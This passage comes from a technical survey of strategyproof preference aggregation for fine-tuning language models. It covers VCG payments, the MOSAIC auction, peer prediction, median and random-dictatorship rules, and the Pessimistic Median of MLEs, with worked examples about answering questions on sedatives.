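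These objections are weaker if the participants are organisations that want a model and expect to pay for it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of departments of one company and hospitals in one city with different specialities. Such participants have similar values but different priorities, and training a separate model for each would cost too much. They have to share the cost of training anyway, so the developer might as well divide it in a way that rewards honesty.

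Each group i reports its size wᵢ and a reward model, which gives every response a non-negative score on a common scale. Group members value a trained model at the average score of its responses. The developer picks the trained model that maximises the size-weighted sum of these values, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. The penalty can be the KL term of ordinary RLHF or one of several other measures.

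Without payments, groups almost always have a reason to lie. Suppose a group's true score for its worst response is 0.2. It can report 0 instead, and training then shifts probability towards responses the group likes better. Sun and colleagues prove that such a lie benefits the group whatever the other groups report, provided that the group's scores differ, the lowest is above zero, and the trained model gives every response some probability. A second theorem covers many cases in which the lowest score is already zero.

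Their payment rule adapts VCG by treating the drift penalty as if it were one more participant. Let W₋ᵢ be the other groups' total value minus the penalty. Group i pays

W₋ᵢ(model trained without i) − W₋ᵢ(model trained with everyone).

A group can then do no better than to report its size and scores honestly, no group ends up with negative utility, and no payment is negative. For the KL penalty and some others, any other strategyproof payment rule can differ from this one only by amounts that don't depend on the paying group's own report.

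The calculation takes a lot of compute, because the developer must train one extra model for each group to find out what would have happened without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but, strictly speaking, loses the guarantee. Or it can stop the extra training runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative payments. If every measured score is within ε of the reported one, measurement errors let group i gain at most 2wᵢε by lying about its scores.

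Their experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In the first, a group that valued harmlessness shared a model with a group that valued humour. In the second, one group valued the quality of summaries and the other valued their faithfulness. To save computation, the researchers trained models on one reward model each, blended them, and chose from a finite set of these blends. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. Once the researchers deducted the payments, honesty gave the highest utility in every case. The proof already implied this for a finite set of models, so the more informative result is that such simple lies work without payments. The groups were simulated, so the experiments can't show how real organisations would behave.

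The proposal also assumes that each group already has a reward model. A hospital, for example, would still have to combine the views of its doctors, nurses and patients, and without payments they might gain by misreporting those views.

### An auction over a single reply

The proof that VCG is strategyproof requires the rule to find the outcome with the highest total reported value, but a language model has too many possible replies to search them all. If the search can miss the best reply, a participant may gain from a lie that leads it to a better one.

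*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem with an auction called MOSAIC, in which advertisers compete to influence a single reply to a user's question, shared by all of them.

1. It generates M candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for each candidate.
3. The platform draws one candidate at random. A candidate's chance is proportional to e^(total reward / τ), with a correction that favours replies the platform's ordinary model would be likely to give. A larger τ gives the advertisers less influence.
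4. Advertisers pay according to a formula from work by Jean-Charles Rochet in 1987.

Truthful reporting is a best strategy for any fixed set of candidates, even a small or poor one. Among all lotteries over the M candidates, the lottery in step 3 exactly maximises the expected total reward minus a penalty for departing from the ordinary model. The VCG argument therefore applies to the choice among these lotteries, whether or not the candidates include the best possible reply.

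If F and C are the only candidates, τ = 1, and an ordinary model is equally likely to give either, the raters' values would give C a 95% chance. Rater 3 would pay about 8.40 on average. Raters 1 and 2 would pay about 0.20 and 0.10 on average, because their reports leave F a small chance.

Soumalias and colleagues tested the auction on 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers, and ran each question 25 times. Candidate replies from the ordinary model rarely mentioned the advertisers. When the platform added short descriptions of them to the prompt, four candidates brought the final reply closer to the theoretical optimum than 20 ordinary ones did, and 20 brought it nearly there. On average, the advertisers gained more than they paid. The truthfulness theorem covers the rewards advertisers report but not the descriptions they write. Soumalias and colleagues say the descriptions should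 be factual and easy to verify, which means someone has to check them.

An advertiser can still end up with negative utility if it dislikes the candidate replies. Staying out might not help, because the other advertisers could still produce a reply it dislikes. This is another consequence of a public outcome, since a bidder who stays out of an ordinary auction has zero utility.

The user has no bid. The platform represents the user's interest only through closeness to its ordinary model, and it chooses τ itself. This may be acceptable for advertising, but using it to decide how a chatbot should answer questions about sedatives would let whoever pays choose the answer and leave out the person who takes the drug.

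### Weights based on past accuracy

A developer can also pay raters in future influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extending a conference paper of 2025, study a platform that repeatedly asks workers which of two responses is right. The questions have answers that the platform can check later, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40. Each worker reports a probability, the platform takes a weighted average, and it trains the model on the result. Once road sensors reveal the answer, the platform updates each worker's weight:

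new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error), where α is a small step size.

Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60% chance that the road is congested. If they report q, their expected squared error is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q². This is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.24, so the honest report keeps the most weight. Reporting 0.8 would raise the expected error to 0.28.

Whether a worker can gain by exaggerating depends on the exact formula. Hao and Duan describe a cruder rule that gives a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one up to 0.5 away, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the same worker would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. They also prove that Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with squared error, can reward exaggeration.

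Their own rule also learns which workers to rely on. Over T rounds with N workers, its total squared error exceeds that of the single best worker by at most 3√(T · ln N / 2). For 50 workers and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.13 per round, on a scale where the maximum error is 1. The bound per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The guarantee assumes that workers care only about their total weight, or about payments that depend on it. A worker who wants less traffic on their own street cares about what the model tells drivers. They could report honestly for months and then use their accumulated weight to lie about that street. Lying in the last round carries no penalty because they have no later weight to lose.

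The method rewards accuracy about a common truth, but it can't reward an honest opinion about values. A pharmacologist can check whether an answer gives the right dose, so accuracy weights could help with that part of the sedative question. No later measurement will show whether the model should have added caveats. If the developer used its own view as the correct answer, raters would earn weight by guessing what the developer thinks. Estimating the correct answer from the reports has a similar flaw. Hao and Duan prove that a common method of this kind isn't truthful, because workers can gain weight by siding with the majority.

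### Rewarding reports that help predict other reports

*Peer prediction* is a family of payment schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check. The developer pays each rater according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. Because the money goes to the raters, these schemes suit paid work much better than VCG does.

Paying raters just for agreeing with each other would be a mistake. Suppose the version with caveats is better for 80 of 100 prompts, and the other raters report this correctly. A rater who always picks that version without reading anything agrees with them 80% of the time. *Aggregation* describes a better scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck, which pays for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one rater's reports help to predict another's. The lazy rater earns nothing under this scheme, because reports that never vary don't help to predict anyone else's.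 A rater who gets every prompt right earns the maximum, which in this example is the payment for about 0.72 bits of mutual information per prompt.

If a rater distorts what they observed, using only that observation and perhaps chance, the result can't have more mutual information with the other raters' reports than the observation had. Honesty is therefore a best strategy for a rater who cares only about the payment.

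Peer prediction could in principle elicit honest opinions about values, because it doesn't need a correct answer. But raters often know things besides their own opinion that help predict others' labels. Suppose rater 3 judges answers by their warnings, while the others care mostly about clarity, and the two qualities are unrelated in the sample. Rater 3's honest labels then don't help predict the others' labels, so rater 3 earns nothing for them. If rater 3 can also see which answers are clear, they can earn more by reporting that instead. The scheme rewards whatever predicts other people's reports, so a rater with a minority view may earn less by reporting it honestly than by imitating the majority.

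The payment also gives a rater no reason to prefer honesty to reversing every label, since reversed labels are just as informative and earn the same payment. And a rater who wants to change the model may accept a smaller payment to do so, for example by lying only about sedatives.

*Aggregation* notes that the developer also needs enough shared questions to estimate how reports are related, and that raters may not understand a complicated formula well enough to respond to it. For RLHF, it says simpler checks, such as measuring agreement between raters or mixing in questions with known answers, are often more practical. These can catch careless work, but an agreement check will also flag a careful rater who honestly disagrees with the rest.

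## Medians when preferences are ordered along a scale

A developer who doesn't want to charge raters can try to avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result by restricting the preference domain. The theorem assumes that raters may rank the outcomes in any order, but some orders are unlikely. In the sedative example, the four behaviours from least to most cautious are F, C, R and S. Few people would rank a full answer first, a refusal second and the two behaviours in between last.

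Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line and each person has a favorite point (their peak) and, on each side of it, likes options less the further they are from it. The definition doesn't restrict how people compare options on opposite sides of their peak. With four options on a line, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median of the reported peaks is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked.

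### Why nobody gains by moving the median

In the ratings example from Conitzer and colleagues, the honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The first rater can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3, but the median stays at 6.

To prove this in general, take an odd number of raters, and let m be the median when a rater with peak p reports honestly. If p equals m, the rater already has their favourite. If p is below m, any other report up to m leaves the median unchanged, and a report above m can only raise it, further from p. The same argument works in reverse if p is above m.

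The menu test gives the same result. A rater's menu is the interval between the two middle reports of the other raters, because the rater can move the median only within it. An honest report produces the point on the menu nearest to the rater's peak, which is the rater's favourite available outcome. In the ratings example, the first rater's menu is {6}, and each of the others can choose anything from 3 to 6. Each rater's favourite on their own menu is 6, so one outcome can satisfy the test for everyone.

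The median is also the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option in a majority vote. In a vote between m and any lower option, the median rater and everyone with a higher peak prefer m, and together they form a majority.

Conitzer and colleagues' ratings example assumes that the rater only wants to bring the median closer to their own rating. In RLHF, raters may care more about which response wins. Suppose rater 1 thinks response X deserves 6 and response Y deserves 5. The others give X a 4 and a 9, and Y a 7 and an 8. The medians are 6 for X and 7 for Y, so training favours Y. If rater 1 instead gives X a 10, its median rises to 9 and training favours X. Raters can't gain by misreporting when the median is the final outcome, but they sometimes can when developers use medians to choose between responses.

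### The median in the sedative example

Raters 1 and 2 rank the behaviours F, C, R, S, and rater 3 ranks them C, F, R, S. Both rankings are single-peaked on the order F, C, R, S. The peaks are F, F and C, so the median is F. Rater 3 can't change it, because the other two peaks are both F.

The Borda rule also selects F if everyone is honest, but rater 3 can make C win by reporting C, R, S, F. This false ranking is also single-peaked, so the developer couldn't prevent the lie by rejecting rankings that aren't single-peaked. Borda can still be manipulated because it counts how raters order the behaviours below their favourite, which doesn't affect the median.

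The median also does not depend on how much raters care. In the earlier case, it would still select F, even though F was worth 2.2 in total and C was worth 2.8.

The median can do much worse in the worst case. Suppose there are k raters, where k is odd, and each rater values their peak at 1 and every other option between 0 and 1. If an option y lies below the median m, everyone with a peak at m or above values m at least as highly as y. At most (k − 1)/2 raters have lower peaks, and each adds at most 1 to y's total. Since the median rater alone adds 1 to m's total, the median always achieves at least 2/(k + 1) of the best possible welfare. That is about twice what a dictatorship guarantees, but only 0.2% with 1,001 raters.

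The loss can be this large if, for example, 500 raters have their peak at one end of the scale, 500 at the other and one in the middle, and the middle option is almost worthless to everyone except that one rater. If every rater loses the same amount for each step away from their peak, the median maximises utilitarian welfare, because moving away from it would take the outcome further from more than half the raters and closer to fewer than half.

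### Moulin's fixed votes

A developer may want a default, or a rule that leans towards caution. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed how to add these without giving anyone a reason to lie. If n raters report peaks p₁, …, pₙ, the designer adds n − 1 fixed votes a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ and selects

median(p₁, …, pₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Each rater faces the same situation as before, because the fixed votes are more reports that the rater can't change. Moulin also proved that these are the only strategyproof rules among those that ask only for peaks, treat raters alike and are Pareto efficient.

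With three raters, the designer has two fixed votes. The results below use the peaks from the sedative example.

| Fixed votes | What the rule does | Result for peaks F, F, C |
|---|---|---|
| F and S | Selects the ordinary median | F |
| F and F | Selects the least cautious peak | F |
| S and S | Selects the most cautious peak | C |
| C and C | Selects C unless every rater wants less caution or every rater wants more | C |

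Someone still has to choose the fixed votes, much as a city has to choose school priorities, and raters may disagree about that choice.

If the designer gives up Pareto efficiency, they can add up to n + 1 fixed votes. With three raters, four fixed votes for S would outweigh the raters, so the outcome would always be refusal.

The designer can also give some raters more say than others. *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) describes such rules in terms of *winning coalitions*, the groups that can keep the outcome on one side of a given point. For example, the model might answer fully only if raters 1 and 3, who are doctors, both want it to. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this description to Moulin's fixed votes, which it calls phantom voters.

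### Opinions that do not fit the scale

Some raters may think that a partial answer is more dangerous than either a full answer or a refusal. Their preferences are *single-dipped*, meaning that they have a worst point on the scale and like an option more the further it is from that point. Economists usually associate these preferences with unwelcome public facilities, such as a prison that residents want far from their homes.

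The median is not strategyproof for these raters. Suppose one rater ranks the behaviours F, S, C, R from best to worst, and the other two raters' favourites are R and S. If the first rater reports honestly, the median is R, their last choice. They can change the median to S, their second choice, by claiming that S is their favourite.

Raters can also gain by misreporting if the model can't produce every behaviour on the scale. Suppose raters report how much detail they want, from 0 to 1, but the model can only give none or all of it. The developer takes the median and rounds it to 0 or 1. A rater with a peak at 0.4 might prefer 1 to 0 because they would rather have too much detail than too little. If their honest report is the median, they get 0, but they may get 1 by reporting 0.9.

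The rater would have no reason to do this if they disliked errors of the same size equally in both directions, because they would then prefer 0 to 1. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, show that more rules are strategyproof when preferences are symmetric in this way, including some that skip infeasible options.

We can also order the raters, instead of the options, from least to most cautious. Their preferences are *single-crossing* if, for every pair of options, the preferred option changes at most once along this order. Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, prove that the median rule is strategyproof on this domain too, even against groups of raters who coordinate their reports.

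### Medians on several scales

Responses vary in more than caution. Suppose one scale measures detail and another measures warnings, both from 0 to 1. The obvious way to extend the median rule is to ask each rater for their ideal combination and take the median on each scale separately.

Each rater can then choose from one interval on the detail scale and another on the warnings scale, so their menu is a rectangle. An honest report gives them the available point nearest their ideal on both scales. This is their favourite point on the menu if their preferences are *separable*, meaning that how they rank levels of detail doesn't depend on the level of warnings, and vice versa.

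Without separability, a rater may gain by lying. Suppose rater 1's ideal is full detail with full warnings, but they would rather have neither than detail without warnings. Rater 2 wants neither, and rater 3 wants full detail without warnings.

| | Detail | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |

Rater 1 can't bring back the warnings, because the other two raters don't want them. But if rater 1 falsely reports 0 for detail, the result has neither detail nor warnings, which rater 1 prefers to detail without warnings.

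*Aggregation* makes the same point about RLHF. If raters' preferences are separable, developers can combine opinions on each criterion independently, but a very helpful response may necessarily involve some risk of harm.

Taking medians separately may also produce a result that everyone likes less than another option. Suppose a developer has three raters vote separately on whether answers about sedatives should include a schedule for reducing the dose, a list of withdrawal symptoms and a helpline number. Each rater values a different item at 3 and the other two at −1 each. Each item loses by two votes to one, so the model includes none of them and everyone gets 0. Including all three would have given everyone 1. Voting this way is strategyproof because the preferences are separable, but the result is not Pareto efficient.

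In 1983, Kim Border and James Jordan studied separable preferences over a box-shaped set of outcomes, where every position on one scale is compatible with every position on the others. They showed that, under their assumptions, a strategyproof rule must work like a median rule on each scale separately, possibly with fixed votes or special coalitions. Barberà and his co-authors extended this approach to grids of discrete options.

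In 1991, Lin Zhou studied a much wider range of preferences, allowing raters to have any that are continuous and convex. Convex means roughly that a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two. Rater 1's concern about detail without warnings can easily take this form. Zhou proved that with these preferences, a strategyproof rule must be dictatorial if its possible outcomes span two or more dimensions. If the outcomes all lie on one line, a rule can be strategyproof without being dictatorial.

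### Trading helpfulness against caution

Suppose responses score between 0 and 1 on helpfulness and on caution, but the two scores can't add up to more than 1. This trade-off makes the set of feasible combinations a triangle instead of a square. Most raters would like a score of 1 on both, and they disagree about how much of each to give up.

With only these two criteria, the trade-off makes the choice one-dimensional again, because the best feasible combinations lie along one edge of the triangle, from all helpfulness to all caution. If each rater has a favourite mix and likes others less the further they lie from it, choosing the median mix is strategyproof. Taking the median helpfulness score and the median caution score separately gives the same result, because the same rater has both.

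This no longer works when we add brevity and require the three scores to total at most 1. Suppose the raters' favourite mixes are as follows.

| | Helpfulness | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Rater 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Rater 3 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Median | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The medians add up to 1½, which no response can achieve. If the developer scales them down, each criterion gets a third. But rater 1 could then report ½ for helpfulness, 0 for caution and ½ for brevity. The medians would be ½, 0 and ½, which need no scaling, and helpfulness would rise from a third to a half. Rater 1 benefits from this lie if they care far more about helpfulness than about the other two criteria.

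Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, study feasible sets that need not be boxes. For the preferences they consider, strategyproof rules are still generalised medians, but they must also satisfy an "intersection property", which ensures that the choices on different scales combine into a feasible outcome. This rules out some medians that are allowed on a box. Zhou's theorem is a further obstacle if raters can have any convex preferences, because mixes of three criteria vary in two dimensions.

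### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues, who proved the 1/k limit on strategyproof methods, propose a median algorithm for RLHF that avoids this limit under extra assumptions. In their March 2025 preprint, k raters each label n comparisons, and each response has d numerical features.

As in the examples of profitable lies, each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. The developer knows the features but has to estimate the weights. The second main assumption is that the average features of the policies the developer can choose fill a box, meaning that each feature's average can take any value in a range, such as −1 to 1, whatever the averages of the others. The proof of the 1/k limit relies on a different shape. In that proof, each response has its own feature, and making one response more likely makes others less likely.

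The algorithm works as follows.

1. It takes each rater's comparisons separately.
2. It computes a *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) for each rater, which is the set of weights that makes their labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. It builds a confidence set of plausible weights around each estimate. The set is narrow where the comparisons are informative and wide where they aren't.
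4. It repeats this for every rater.
5. It considers every way of picking one set of weights from each confidence set, and each time takes the median weight for every feature.
6. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward it would get under any of these medians.
7. It returns the policy with the highest score.

Steps 6 and 7 are the "pessimistic" part of the algorithm. If the data don't show whether the median weight on a feature is positive or negative, moving that feature's average away from zero might be a mistake, so in the simplest case the algorithm keeps it at zero.

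### What the algorithm does with unlimited data

With unlimited, sufficiently varied data, each confidence set shrinks to a single point. The algorithm can then compute the median weight for every feature exactly, and it chooses the policy with the highest reward under those medians. Because the feasible set is a box, it can set each feature independently, to 1 if the median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative.

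With an odd number of raters and no zero weights, the median is positive exactly when most raters have positive weights. The algorithm therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, in which raters say only whether they want more or less of it. It is strategyproof for the same reason as any majority vote between two options. It also makes the lie in the earlier example ineffective. There, one of eleven raters claimed a weight of 10 on a feature nobody cared about, but the other ten weights are zero, so the median is zero.

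The size of the weights matters again if the feasible set isn't a box, as in the triangle, where helpfulness and caution can total at most 1.

| | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rater 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The best policy under the median weights is all caution, even though raters 1 and 3 both prefer helpfulness. If rater 1 claims a weight of 1 on helpfulness, the median rises to 0.8 and the best policy becomes all helpfulness.

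Actual training may often violate the box assumption. With 20 features, the assumption requires a policy for each of about a million combinations of extreme values. But features of text tend to vary together. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

### The gain from lying with limited data

With limited data, raters may have a small incentive to exaggerate. For example, a rater with a weight of 0.1 on a feature might label 100 pairs whose responses differ by 1 on that feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers the response with more of the feature only about 52.5% of the time. In slightly more than a quarter of such samples, most of the rater's honest labels favor the response with less of the feature. The rater could avoid this by always choosing the response with more of it, as someone with a much larger weight would.

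The rater doesn't have much to gain, however. Moving the feature from −1 to 1 is worth only 0.2 to them, and their labels affect the result only if the other raters are closely divided. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general bound on the gain from lying that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gain ≤ constant · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κᵢ measures how poorly rater i's comparisons cover the policies the algorithm might choose. A rater can't change κᵢ by lying, because it depends on which comparisons they receive and not on their labels. κᵢ has to account for all of these policies, since a lie could lead to any of them. If the developer only needs honesty to be best when everyone else is honest, the comparisons only need to cover the policy that results from honest reports.

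The developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater to halve the bound. The constant can also be large because it contains the factor 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where L and B limit the size of the features and weights. This factor is about 5 if LB is 1 and about 150 if LB is 5. Large reward differences make labels predictable, so further labels give little information about their size.

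### Testing the welfare claim

The second bound concerns how far average welfare falls short of the best possible if all raters are honest:

shortfall ≤ constant · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + constant · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, using whichever rater's data cover it worst. The first term shrinks as the number of raters grows. This relies on a claim in the proof that the median weights approach the average weights. The second term reflects errors in estimating the weights.

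The second term also contains the number of raters, k. Ignoring the logarithm, ten times as many raters would each need to label a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the term constant, or a thousand times as many in total. This is probably too pessimistic, because the proof replaces the raters' true weights with estimates one at a time and adds up the errors. If every rater's estimated weight on a feature is off by at most ε, the median is off by at most ε, however many raters there are.

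The first term has a more serious problem. Suppose there is one feature, and three raters give it weights of +0.1, +0.1 and −1. The median is +0.1, so with unlimited data the algorithm sets the feature to 1, and the raters' total reward is −0.8. Setting the feature to −1 would have given +0.8. The algorithm has chosen the worst feasible policy for utilitarian welfare, even though all the raters were honest.

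Adding raters doesn't remove the shortfall. If two thirds of the population have a weight of +0.1 and one third have −1, the average weight is about −0.27. As the sample grows, the median settles at +0.1 and the shortfall stays at about 0.53 per rater, while the first term of the bound would fall towards zero.

The proof samples the raters' weights independently from a *sub-Gaussian* distribution, where extreme values are about as rare as in a bell curve or rarer. The example satisfies this condition because its weights all lie between -1 and 1. The proof wrongly treats it as unlikely that more than half the raters are noticeably above the average. In the example, two thirds of them are above it by about 0.37.

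The proof requires the population's mean and median weights to be equal on every feature. This holds, for example, if raters' weights are spread symmetrically around the average. With unlimited data and a box centred on zero, the mean and median only need to have the same sign on every feature for the chosen policy to be optimal. Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim convergence to the optimal policy in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, where they mention only assumptions about coverage.

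### Checking whether opinions have the right structure

The theorems assume that preferences are single-peaked or separable, but whether opinions about AI behaviour meet either condition is an empirical question. A developer could test for single-peakedness by asking raters to rank F, C, R and S for many sensitive questions. A rater whose preferences are single-peaked on this order never ranks the middle option last among any three. A third of all possible rankings pass this test, so the developer would need to find that well over a third of raters' rankings pass before concluding that the scale describes people's opinions.

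Ordinary RLHF data are poorly suited to testing whether raters' preferences are single-peaked on the same scale. Raters compare sampled responses that may differ in accuracy, tone and length as well as caution, and few raters see the full range of behaviours for the same prompt. A cycle in majority preferences would show that raters' preferences are not all single-peaked on the same scale, but the absence of cycles wouldn't show that they are. The relevant scale may also change with the subject, since caution might explain most disagreements about sedatives but few about poetry.

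Developers could check the welfare assumption more directly by estimating each rater's weights and comparing the mean with the median on every feature. They would have to interpret large weights carefully, because a rater who labels consistently can look like one who cares a lot. If the mean and median have opposite signs, a minority with strong views disagrees with a majority whose views are milder. The median rule gives the feature the sign the majority favors, however strongly the minority objects.

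## Voting on pairs of responses and choosing a rater at random

A median works only if the options lie on a scale. If they don't, a developer can still get a strategyproof rule by choosing one rater at random and following only that rater's preferences, or by splitting the model's behaviour into many choices between two responses and having raters vote on each.

### Drawing one rater from a hat

Suppose the developer draws one of the three raters' rankings at random and gives the model that rater's favourite behaviour. F then has a two-thirds chance of being chosen, and C has a one-third chance. A ranking matters only if the developer draws it, and an honest ranking then gets the rater their favourite, so nobody has a reason to lie. This rule is called a random dictatorship. Unlike an ordinary dictatorship, it can give every rater the same chance of deciding the outcome.

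In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) listed random dictatorship among three "unattractive" strategyproof rules. His main theorem shows that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. A corollary, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, shows that the rule must be a random dictatorship if there are at least three alternatives, rankings have no ties, and an alternative has no chance of being chosen when everyone ranks some other alternative above it.

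Gibbard's rules use only rankings. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Hylland showed that using utilities instead can't give C a better chance, even if all the raters like it almost as much as their favourites. In his theorem, participants report a utility for each of three or more alternatives, and each has a single favourite. If the rule is strategyproof and selects everyone's shared favourite whenever there is one, it must be a random dictatorship. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof.

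In the main step for two raters, Dutta and colleagues first show that each rater controls a fixed share of the probability when the other rater likes their second choice almost as much as their first. These shares are λ for rater 1 and 1 − λ for rater 2. Suppose rater 1 ranks F first and R last, rater 2 ranks R first and F last, and both like C almost as much as their favourite. Let f, c and r be the probabilities of F, C and R.

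- Consider a rater 1 who really likes C best, F almost as much, and R not at all. Honesty gives C a chance of about λ. Claiming to like F best would give F or C a chance of f + c, so strategyproofness requires λ ≥ f + c.
- Consider a rater 2 who really likes C best, R almost as much, and F not at all. By the same argument, 1 − λ ≥ r + c.

Adding these gives 1 ≥ f + r + 2c. Since f + c + r = 1, c must be zero. A strategyproof rule never lowers an alternative's chance when somebody's utility for it rises, so C can't have a higher chance when the raters like it less.

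Choosing a rater at random can be very wasteful. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but agree on the second choice, which a random dictatorship never selects. Free text makes this situation more likely, since two raters who would both be happy with a response may each have a slightly different ideal wording.

The theorem relies on people being able to like two alternatives almost equally. Dutta and colleagues analyze the case of two raters and three alternatives when utilities can only move in fixed steps between 0 and 1. With steps of one eighth, a strategyproof rule can give a compromise up to a one-ninth chance when the raters have opposite rankings and both value the compromise at a half or more. This maximum falls to zero as the steps shrink. A coarse rating form would not help, because it limits what raters can report without changing their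 actual utilities.

In 2002, the same three economists proved a similar theorem for outcomes that form a convex set with at least two dimensions, such as all possible mixes of helpfulness, caution and brevity. The theorem assumes that each person has one ideal point and strictly convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is better than either.

When a rater likes several responses equally, the developer needs a way to choose among them. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, meaning that no other lottery would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

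### The impact of a model

Wojtowicz and colleagues find additional strategyproof rules by restricting both the model's task and the preferences raters can have. In their setting, a *query* is a prompt with two candidate responses, and the model only has to choose between them. As in the earlier median method, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's numerical features.

For each query, let α be the first response's features minus the second's, and let p be the probability that the model gives the first response. If rater n has weights θₙ, they gain α·θₙ from getting the first response instead of the second. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) The paper defines the model's *impact* as

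ψ = average over queries of α(p − ½).

Rater n's welfare, measured against a model that tosses a coin on every query, is then θₙ·ψ.

For example, suppose the features are detail and caution, and users ask two queries equally often. In one, the first response has one more unit of detail, so α = (1, 0). In the other, it has one unit less detail and two more of caution, so α = (−1, 2). The model gives the first response 90% of the time in one case and 60% in the other. Its impact is

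½ [0.4 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (−1, 2)] = (0.15, 0.10).

A rater with weights (2, 1) gets 2 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.40. Calculating by query gives the same answer, since the rater gains 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 on the first query and nothing on the second, for an average of 0.4.

Welfare is linear in the impact because a rater applies the same weights to every query, so the weights factor out of the average. In this example, the impact consists of two numbers, which are enough to work out every rater's welfare however many queries there are. In general, the impact has one number for each feature.

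As the developer varies the choice probabilities between 0 and 1, the possible impacts fill a convex shape with flat sides. The shape is symmetric around the coin-tossing model because reversing every choice reverses the sign of the impact. Each rater's ideal is a corner of the shape, where the model always gives the response the rater prefers.

### A vote on every query

The developer can now hold a vote on each query, and the votes determine the probability of the first response. An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely, and a response that gets every vote must have probability 1. Majority rule meets both conditions, as does giving each response a probability equal to its share of the votes.

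Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. A rater's welfare is a sum over queries, and each vote affects only its own query. Voting for the worse response can only make that response more likely. Voting honestly is therefore best on every query, and so best overall.

The proof assumes that a rater's gains add up across queries, but not that they are linear in any features. The developer needs the features to predict how raters would vote on queries they have never seen. Gains may fail to add up if, for example, a rater cares mostly that the model treats men and women alike. How they want it to answer a woman then depends on how it answers a man, and they may gain by voting against their real opinion on one of the two queries.

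Majority rule is not a random dictatorship, but it doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem, because the theorem assumes that raters could rank the policies in any order. With two queries, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them without ties, but only eight of these rankings are possible if a rater's gains add up across queries. For example, if a rater's favourite policy gives the first response to both queries, the policy that gives the second response to both must be their least favourite, whereas the theorem requires that they could also rank it second.

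If each response's probability equals its share of the votes, the rule is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random for each query and gives the response that rater prefers. This is true even though every rater's vote counts on every query.

### Replacing the lottery with one set of parameters

A developer could run a random dictatorship by training a model for each rater and picking one at random for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single set of weights can give every rater the same expected welfare. They consider a model with weights θ that gives the first response with probability σ(α·θ).

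They prove that the impact is the gradient, or slope, of a strictly convex function of θ, so different weights produce different impacts unless they differ only in ways that affect no query. They also show that every impact inside the shape has weights that produce it. A random dictatorship's impact is an average of the raters' ideal corners, so it usually lies inside. If it lies on the edge, for instance when all the raters agree on every query, the model can get as close to it as the developer likes, but only with larger and larger weights.

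A model can match the impact without matching the vote on every query. Suppose detail is the only feature, and two raters want more of it while one wants less. The responses differ by one unit of detail in half the queries and by two units in the other half. A random dictatorship gives the more detailed response two thirds of the time in both cases. A model with a single weight of about 0.42 gives the more detailed response 60% of the time when the difference is one unit and 70% when it is two. The impact is the same because the loss on the one-unit queries exactly offsets the gain on the two-unit queries, where each choice changes the detail twice as much.

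This works only if two units of detail matter exactly twice as much as one. If a rater gained nothing from the second unit, their welfare would be about 9% closer to zero under the single model than under the lottery. The developer also needs to know each rater's weights and how often each query will come up.

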